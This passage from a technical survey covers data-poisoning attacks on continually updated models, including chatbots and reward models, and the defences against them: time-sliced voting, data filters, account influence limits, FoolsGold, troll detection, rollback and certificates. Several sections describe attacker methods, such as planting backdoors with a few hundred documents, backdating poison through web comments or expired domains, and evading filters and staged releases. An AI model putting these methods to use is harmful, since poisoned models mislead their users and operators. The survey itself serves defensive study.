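Eleven attacker-controlled models is also the most that any vote among 24 can withstand, because an attacker who controls 12 can tie even a unanimous vote. An operator can calculate the limit for each answer, since it knows how each month's model voted. The limit applies to the winning answer whether or not that answer is correct.

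Each model could instead train on several months of data, which would give it more examples. This does not affect the guarantee for earliness, because if an attack began seven months ago, every model whose training period ended before then is still clean. But it weakens the guarantee for duration, because the training periods now overlap and one bad month appears in several of them. If every model trains on n months, an attack that fills d calendar months reaches d + n − 1 models. The result of the 20-to-4 vote is guaranteed only if the attack reaches at most seven models.

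| Months of data per model | Longest attack that cannot change the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months |
| 3 | 5 months |
| 6 | 2 months |
| 12 | None |

If each model trains on 12 months of data, an attack confined to one month contaminates the training data of 12 models, which may be enough to reverse the vote. Even if each model trains on only one month, a two-day attack that spans the end of a month contaminates the data of two models.

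The models must also be independent of one another. If the operator made each month's model by updating the previous one, poison from January could survive into February's model and later ones, as the backdoor in Pythia partly did. To get these guarantees, the operator has to train each model from a common starting point that the attacker could not have influenced, which means giving up online learning in the strict sense.

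### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 dated news headlines, which the models had to sort into categories. They simulated a service that collects data continuously and releases an updated model every month.

Without voting, a model trained on only the latest month was the most accurate, at 54.09%. A model trained on the latest twelve months reached 53.15%. An operator who looked only at accuracy would choose the shortest window, and an attacker who controlled a single month would then control all the training data. But in this test, using the twelve-month window instead lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

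Voting among 24 monthly models protected a sizeable share of predictions against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, and eleven months is the most that 24 models allow. Protection against eight months requires at least 21 of the 24 models to agree before the attack, assuming the attacked models would otherwise have voted correctly, so the monthly models must have agreed closely on these headlines. The method suits headline sorting well because most words that mark a story as sport or politics mean the same from one year to the next.

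The number of models matters less than the time they cover. At Composer's pace of one version every five hours, the latest 24 versions would cover only five days. A unanimous vote would protect only against attacks that began within the previous 55 hours.

### Patient groups and real changes

A group that persists long enough can defeat the vote. To win a majority of 24 monthly models, it has to change 13 of them. If 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in each, as in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the group needs 3,250 documents. That is not many, so the protection comes mainly from making the group keep up its effort for over a year, which should deter pranksters more than a government or a company with money at stake.

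The vote also delays a sudden real change. If the right answer to a question changes and every later model learns the new one, the old answer still wins or ties for 12 months, and the new one wins in the thirteenth. Using weekly models would cut the delay to 13 weeks, but also cut the longest possible protection from 11 months to 11 weeks. No choice of period makes the delay shorter than the protection, because the vote treats a real change and a persistent attack the same way.

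How much the delay matters depends on the question. A chatbot's refusal to help with a crime should not change because of what users sent last month, so a year's delay would do little harm there, but it would be unacceptable for the name of a head of government. An operator could use the vote only for behaviour that should stay stable, although Wang and Feizi's main test does not show how well that would work in a chatbot.

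### When dates are wrong

Whether attackers can forge timestamps depends on who records them. A company that collects ratings can record when each one arrives, and users cannot alter those times. Dates on web pages are much less reliable.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who post comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a recent web crawl, and simulated how false comments would fare in a typical data-cleaning process. About 0.13% of attempts across all pages would end up in training data, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. If the operator dates each document by when the page first appeared, a comment posted today under a 2019 article counts as 2019 data, so the group can place comments in the data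 for as many past months as it likes.

Attackers can also change old data by buying expired web domains. Some image datasets contain only a list of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* found that whoever bought the expired domains on such a list could replace the pictures years after the list was published. For each of the ten datasets in the paper's cost analysis, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images for no more than $60 a year.

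Dating each item by when the operator collected it, and keeping that copy, prevents both tricks. But a false comment that stays online may appear in every later crawl, so an hour's work can become a years-long attack. The operator could count only the first copy of any text. But Li and colleagues chose by default to remove duplicates only within each month, because removing them across months might discard pages on which a few important facts had changed.

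### Voting on free text

Votes on headlines are easy to count because the list of categories is fixed. Votes between chatbots are harder to count, since two that agree completely may still phrase an answer differently. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100 possible 100-token answers, and 24 models might give 24 different ones.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, had the models vote on each token of the answer. The system adds the winning token, and all the models continue from there. Their stability guarantee covers the exact wording of the answer, while their validity guarantee only rules out a particular harmful continuation. They divided the data into groups without regard to date and counted poisoned examples rather than months.

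In one test, a set of preference feedback was divided among 20 models. The following figures are the average number of tokens that the guarantees covered under plain voting, with the range across three types of model.

| Poisoned examples | Exact wording guaranteed | Harmful continuation ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8–6.3 tokens | 20–25 tokens |
| 9 | 0.3–0.5 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

A guarantee against nine examples would be of little use to a service with millions of users. Dividing the data by date would help against a burst, because all the burst's examples would go to one or two models instead of being spread across all 20. Combining the two ideas seems an obvious next step, but Ghitu and Wicker did not test it.

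Voting worked much better than these guarantees suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any guarantee covered, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but at most 5.7% of the time against the 20-model vote. If the poison was spread evenly, each model trained on a twentieth of the poisoned examples, perhaps too few to learn from.

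The vote also takes a lot of computation, since every model has to process every token. In a larger test with 500 small models that chose tools for an AI agent, an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the models in parallel removes most of the delay but requires more hardware. The guarantees also cover only the fine-tuning data. All the models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in it would affect every vote.

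## Defences that check data, accounts and updates before they take effect

The voting method limits the effect of a burst of coordinated data without anyone having to detect it. An operator can also try to detect the burst by checking the data before training, the accounts when deciding how much each should count, or the updated model before release. These checks all compare something new with a record of what is normal, so they can also flag a genuine change in the world as an attack.

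### Testing each example against trusted data

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate email. In this "dictionary attack", the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. Recipients correctly label these messages as spam, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate email. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

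One defence, called "reject on negative impact", tests each new email before the filter learns from it. The operator draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails from an existing collection, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new email, and compares their mistakes on the test emails. After five such trials, the operator discards the new email if adding it caused too many extra mistakes on average.

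In a small preliminary test, training on a dictionary-attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while training on an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those figures caught every attack email without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam emails.

The method failed against a more focused attack. A contractor who wants to stop a customer from reading a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the rival's name and products, so that the filter later blocks the bid. In tests where the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The trusted collection contains no such bid, so the harm does not show up in the trials.

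The method also examines emails one at a time, so it can miss an email that does no measurable harm alongside 20 others but may do harm together with a thousand like it. Running several training trials for every new example is practical for a filter that counts words, but not for a large language model. If the world has changed since the operator collected the trusted emails, new emails that reflect the change may lower accuracy on the trusted ones, in which case the operator will discard them.

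### Filtering a stream

Filters that need less computation check only the example itself. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) shows when four such filters can protect a classifier that learns from one example at a time.

The classifier is a logistic regression with parameters θ. Each example has an input x and a label y, which is +1 or −1, and one gradient step moves θ by a positive multiple of yx. To steer θ to a target, the attacker needs examples that pass the filter and whose yx points in the right direction. A filter that accepts every input close to zero therefore lets the attacker move θ in any direction, though only slightly at each step.

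| Filter | What it accepts | When an attack is fast | When an attack is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Any input up to a maximum length | Always | Never |
| Outside labelling | Any input up to that length, with a label the attacker does not choose | If accepted examples, including very small ones, push straight towards the target | If no combination of accepted examples pushes that way |
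| Distance to class average | Inputs close to the average for their label | If the accepted region for either label includes zero | If every accepted example pushes away from the target |
| Slab | Inputs close to the average for their label, measured only along the line joining the two averages | If the accepted band for either label includes zero | If neither band includes zero and the target lies the opposite way |

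"Fast" means the number of examples grows only logarithmically with the precision the attacker wants. Between the two extremes, an attack may work but need more examples or more carefully chosen ones.

With a single feature, the last two filters are the same. Suppose honest positive examples average +2 and honest negative ones average −2. If the filter accepts any example within 1.5 of the average for its label, accepted positive examples lie between 0.5 and 3.5, and accepted negative ones between −3.5 and −0.5. All of them push θ up, so no number of accepted examples can reverse the classifier. If the filter accepts any example within 2.5, an attacker can send −0.5 with a positive label, which pushes θ down.

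Wang and colleagues tested all the filters except outside labelling on breast cancer data, two image tasks and film reviews. In one set of tests, the attacker added 80 to 200 examples at the end of the stream and tried to reverse the classifier. The slab filter could block this attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The size limit was the weakest filter.

In another set of tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream, at random positions, and tried to cause mistakes throughout. The classifier usually made the fewest mistakes when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the stream, so even a well-chosen filter discarded a lot of clean data. Stricter filters removed so many clean examples that the classifier learned too slowly.

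The attack did the most damage on film reviews, where it could cause more mistakes than there were poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues explain this with an artificial task that has 10,000 features, in which each clean example gives information about only one feature. Over 10,000 clean examples, each feature's weight is updated about once, by up to 1. Each of the attacker's 1,000 examples can change every weight by up to 0.01, for a total of up to 10 per weight. The attacker can then make the classifier wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples. When there is only one feature and every clean example reveals the whole pattern, the same share of poison causes mistakes on at most 10% of clean examples.

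These attackers wanted to ruin the whole classifier, and the slab filter would probably do much worse against a backdoor with a rare trigger. If almost no honest example contains the trigger, the two class averages barely differ on that feature, so adding the trigger hardly changes an example's score. Wang and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

They also calculated the class averages from clean data that the attacker could not alter. An operator who never updates those averages will eventually reject honest data because of drift. If the operator updates them from the stream, a group can shift them, as in Kloft and Laskov's intrusion detector.

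### Why a cap on each account is not enough

An operator who knows which account sent each example can limit each account's influence on training. If 10,000 honest users send one rating each and a single account sends 5,000, that account supplies a third of the data. A cap of one rating per account reduces its share to 0.01%.

The attacker needs 5,000 accounts to get back to a one-third share. If the attacker has k accounts, honest users have N and every account reaches the cap, the attacker's share is k/(N+k), whatever the cap is. Lowering the cap further only discards more data from active honest users. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

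Differential privacy, a technique for hiding individuals' data in a model, limits influence in a similar way. During training, it shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026) found that this made it harder for coordinated groups to influence neural network classifiers. They see this as a drawback as well as a protection, because the groups they consider include job applicants seeking fairer treatment from automated screening.

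The formal guarantee of differential privacy weakens quickly as a group grows. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. For k records, the limit is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one record can raise a probability by at most about 11%, but the limit for 69 records is a factor of almost 1,000. More noise gives a smaller ε but makes the model less accurate.

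### Making accounts earn their influence

A recommender can let accounts earn influence by being right, instead of giving every account the same limit. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a method that does this separately for each user who receives recommendations.

When an account rates an item, the system records how far the rating moved its prediction for another user. If that user later rates the same item, the system checks whether the move made the prediction more accurate. Helpful ratings increase the account's influence and harmful ones reduce it. On the next item, the account can do no more harm than the net good it has done so far, plus a small allowance. If each account's allowance is c/n, a group of n fake accounts can do at most c of net damage in total. For example, giving each new account an allowance of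 0.001 limits 1,000 fake accounts to 1 unit of net damage.

Honest newcomers get the same small allowance, so the system ignores much of their information at first. The information lost from each honest account grows in proportion to log(n/c). Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same guarantee must lose about this much in the worst case. With c = 1, raising n from a thousand fake accounts to a million doubles the loss. A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore everybody, so it would be useless.

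Some fake accounts will look well informed by luck. If 1,024 accounts guess at random whether a user will like each of ten films, on average one of them will get all ten right. The system cannot distinguish that account from a perceptive new user until it has more ratings.

The limit also applies to net damage over time, not to damage on any one day. A group can rate honestly for months to build up influence, then use it all in one evening. Because its earlier ratings improved the recommendations, the total stays within the limit despite the concentrated damage that evening. The method also counts only the immediate effect of a rating, although a rating can mislead later predictions too.

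### Accounts that push in the same direction

Fake accounts with a shared goal tend to send similar data, so an operator can look for that similarity. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents FoolsGold, a defence of this kind for federated learning.

An attack can need very few fake devices. In one experiment, ten honest devices each held images of a different handwritten digit. When one fake device joined with images of ones labelled as sevens, the final model classified 35.9% of ones as sevens. With two fake devices, the figure was 96.2%. Only one honest device held correctly labelled ones, so the two fakes outnumbered it on that digit.

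FoolsGold adds up each device's updates over time, measures the angle between every pair of totals, and lowers the learning rate of devices whose totals point in similar directions. It ignores the length of an update because an attacker can change that freely, whereas changing the direction would weaken the attack. Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold reduced both mislabelling and backdoor attacks on four datasets, without needing an estimate of how many attackers there were. An earlier defence, Multi-Krum, needs such an estimate and can withstand at most 33% attackers.

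FoolsGold works only against groups, because a lone attacker has no partner sending similar updates. It also takes a lot of computation on a large service. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. A million accounts would require about 500 billion comparisons.

A more basic problem is that honest users can also send similar feedback. Suppose a country elects a new leader and thousands of users correct a chatbot that still names the old one. Their corrections arrive within a few days and push the model in the same direction, just as feedback from fake accounts would. FoolsGold assumes that honest participants have different data, which is not true when they are all responding to the same event. It includes a "pardoning" step to reduce the number of honest participants it wrongly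 penalises, but similarity alone cannot show whether a group is genuine.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that helps users decide whom to interact with. Its guarantee holds for every honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can coexist without anyone having to decide between them. A company that trains one model for everybody cannot give each group its own answer in this way.

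### Separating helpful users from trolls

Another approach is to check whether each user's feedback is believable. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this on a classifier that learns from users which chat messages are safe. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, half of the users were trolls, and the standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The training data contained only 200 messages, about ten from each user.

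Their best method trains several models, each on part of the data, and uses them to predict the labels in the rest. It discards all the data from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, then discards any remaining labels that disagree.

The table shows the final classifier's error rate. "Gaslighting" trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and label them all as safe.

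| Method | No trolls | Standard trolls | Trolls who label everything safe | Gaslighting trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Discard exactly the trolls' examples | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Discarding both worked well against most trolls because they misbehaved repeatedly, and a pattern over ten messages is easier to see than one bad label. With standard trolls, it found 83% of the troll examples, but it was wasteful because only 54% of what it discarded was troll data.

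Every filter except one raised the classifier's error rate against gaslighting trolls. The exception, which softens suspicious labels instead of discarding them, made no difference. The higher error rates are hard to explain, because discarding suspicious users removed 63% of these trolls' examples and none from honest users.

Ju and colleagues also used real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. In one sample, paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be poor. Here too, looking at each user's whole record helped to identify bad messages.

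A coordinated group could evade the method by using each account only once, which leaves no record to examine. Another weakness is that the models that judge the users also learn from them. In the standard test, about 40% of the labels were wrong, so the correct view still had a majority. If a group supplied most of the labels in a short window, the models could learn its view and the method could discard the honest users.

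### Validation gates and rollback

Checks on an updated model can catch damage that earlier checks missed. A validation gate, such as Cursor's release tests, blocks an update if its test results are bad. In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users before everyone else. Rollback, which OpenAI used after its GPT-4o update, returns the system to an earlier checkpoint.

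Kloft and Laskov calculated how much protection such a rule gives their intrusion detector. If the detector's false-alarm rate, the fraction of honest traffic it rejects, rises above a limit α, the system restores a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning.

The argument extends the earlier one about a steady attack, in which attackers supply a fraction ν of the data and D is the distance the centre has moved, in radii. With each arriving point, the attackers push the centre forward by ν/n on average. As long as the rule has not been broken, the detector accepts at least a fraction 1−α of honest points, which pull the centre back by at least (1−ν)(1−α)D/n. But the detector tends to reject the honest points that lie farthest behind, so the ones it accepts are slightly biased towards the attackers' side. This bias adds at most (1−ν)α/n. The push and pull balance at

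D = (ν + α(1−ν)) / ((1−ν)(1−α)),

and the expected shift cannot exceed this value. With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, the limit is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 from the earlier formula.

The rule prevents the runaway shift that could follow once the detector begins to reject honest traffic, but it does not stop an attack that needs only a small shift. In the web-traffic simulation, attackers with 16% of the traffic succeeded. They needed a shift of 0.18 radii, which is below the limit of 0.20 radii for that share when α = 0.5%.

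The operator also needs enough honest data to measure false alarms reliably. Suppose the normal false alarm rate is 0.1% and the limit is 0.5%. A check on 500 honest requests would exceed the limit by chance about one time in 70, while a check on 10,000 almost never would. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data until the estimate is reliable, for example for 24 hours. A service with less traffic would have to wait longer.

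The proof assumes that honest traffic does not drift. If it drifts, more of it falls outside the radius and the false-alarm rate rises. The rule then restores an even older state, which fits the new traffic no better. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from learning might also try to trigger the rule.

Rollback works only if the operator still has a checkpoint from before the attack. If a service keeps only five days of checkpoints, an attack that goes unnoticed for a week affects all of them. The operator must also remove the group's data before retraining, or the model may learn the same behaviour again.

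### Why a general test can miss a narrow change

A gate can block only what its tests measure. Suppose one question in a 1,000-question benchmark concerns the subject that a group has targeted. If the model's answer to that question changes from right to wrong, its score drops by 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between versions. If no question covers the subject, the score can stay the same, which may be why general-knowledge scores stayed almost level in the feedback-poisoning tests by Hillel and colleagues.

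A staged release has the same limitation. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one conversation in a million and the trial covers 10,000 conversations, the trigger has only a 1% chance of appearing during the trial.

The operator could test each update on many narrow subjects separately, but this creates false alarms. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance 1% of the time, a harmless update will fail about ten of them. At one release every five hours, staff would have to investigate almost 50 false alarms a day. They could concentrate on subjects with a sudden surge in feedback, although news events would also cause such surges.

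### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about these checks can choose data that pass them. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate guarantees against attackers who watch the model and change their data in response. They assume that each data point comes from the attacker with probability ε (here the attacker's share, not the privacy measure above), and that the attacker can see the model's parameters and send any point within a permitted range. Each guarantee, called a certificate, is an upper limit on the average damage the attacker can do in the long run, whatever strategy they use.

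The calculation uses a function λ that assigns a number to each possible state θ of the model. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the model is in state θ, and let θ′ be its state after the next update. For any suitable λ, the long-run average damage is at most the largest possible value of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

taken over all states and all points the attacker may send. When these quantities are added up over many steps, the λ terms cancel except at the beginning and end, which leaves only the damage.

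A running average is a simple example. Let θ be its distance above the true value, and suppose the honest points average out to the true value while the attacker sends points a distance z above it. The expected next state is (1−η)θ + ηεz. With ℓ(θ) = θ and λ(θ) = θ/η, the expression simplifies to εz. If attackers supply 5% of the points and those points are always within 1 of the true value, the long-run average shift is at most 0.05, however the attackers adapt.

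The step size η cancels out of this result, but it still matters in a burst. The certificate covers an attacker who supplies the same expected share at every step, averaged over unlimited time, so it does not limit what a group can do by sending all its data in one hour. Temporal aggregation gives a guarantee for that case.

Bose and colleagues use the certificates to choose settings for two defences. One, for estimating an average, adds random noise to each update and adjusts how much noise goes in each direction. They report that this greatly reduced the error under attack in simulations with 20 dimensions. This is surprising because noise itself adds error, and an attacker who can see the current estimate can keep pushing it further in whichever direction it is already off. The benefit may depend on the particular attacker simulated.

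For linear classifiers, one defence is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Each step first multiplies the parameters θ by 1−ησ, where η is the learning rate and σ is the strength of the penalty. When inputs have a length of at most 1, this keeps the length of θ below 1/σ, whatever data an attacker submits. But like weight decay in AdamW, the shrinking also makes the model forget earlier training, with an effective window of about 1/(ησ) steps. Doubling σ halves both the maximum length and the window.

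Bose and colleagues tested these classifiers on pairs of image classes, with attackers supplying 1% to 5% of the data. Three kinds of attack did less damage than the certificates allowed. They then tested a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that the chatbot can learn from the scores. They used HelpSteer, a public collection of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Both the certificates and the attacks revealed badly chosen settings that left the reward model vulnerable.

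This reward model was much simpler than the ones companies use. BERT, an older language model, turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and training on the ratings adjusted only a linear formula applied to those numbers. Bose and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the reward model's scores, and they leave deep learning to future work. A certificate for a full language model would have to cover training that changes billions of parameters and how an error in the scores affects what the chatbot writes.

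### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews many of these defences in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), its classification of attacks and countermeasures. NIST says that attacks that make a model worse at everything can usually be detected, because they worsen standard measures such as accuracy. To prevent them, it suggests cleaning the training data and using training methods that tolerate bad examples, including votes among several models.

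NIST is much less optimistic about stopping attacks on a few chosen inputs, which it calls "notoriously challenging to defend against". It cites a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that defence is impossible in some cases where the attacker targets a subgroup of the data. It suggests controlling who can change the training data, checking the data, recording where they came from and, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable, using differential privacy. It warns that data cleaning works less well against backdoors when only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, and that most backdoor defences were built for image classifiers with fixed triggers.

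NIST's warning about online learning cites the attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter and the case of Tay. NIST says Tay updated in real time from user interactions, but the public evidence does not establish that.

NIST also suggests "poison forensics", which traces a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. An operator could use it after a rollback to decide which data to leave out of the next update, provided the service had kept the data and a record of who sent them.
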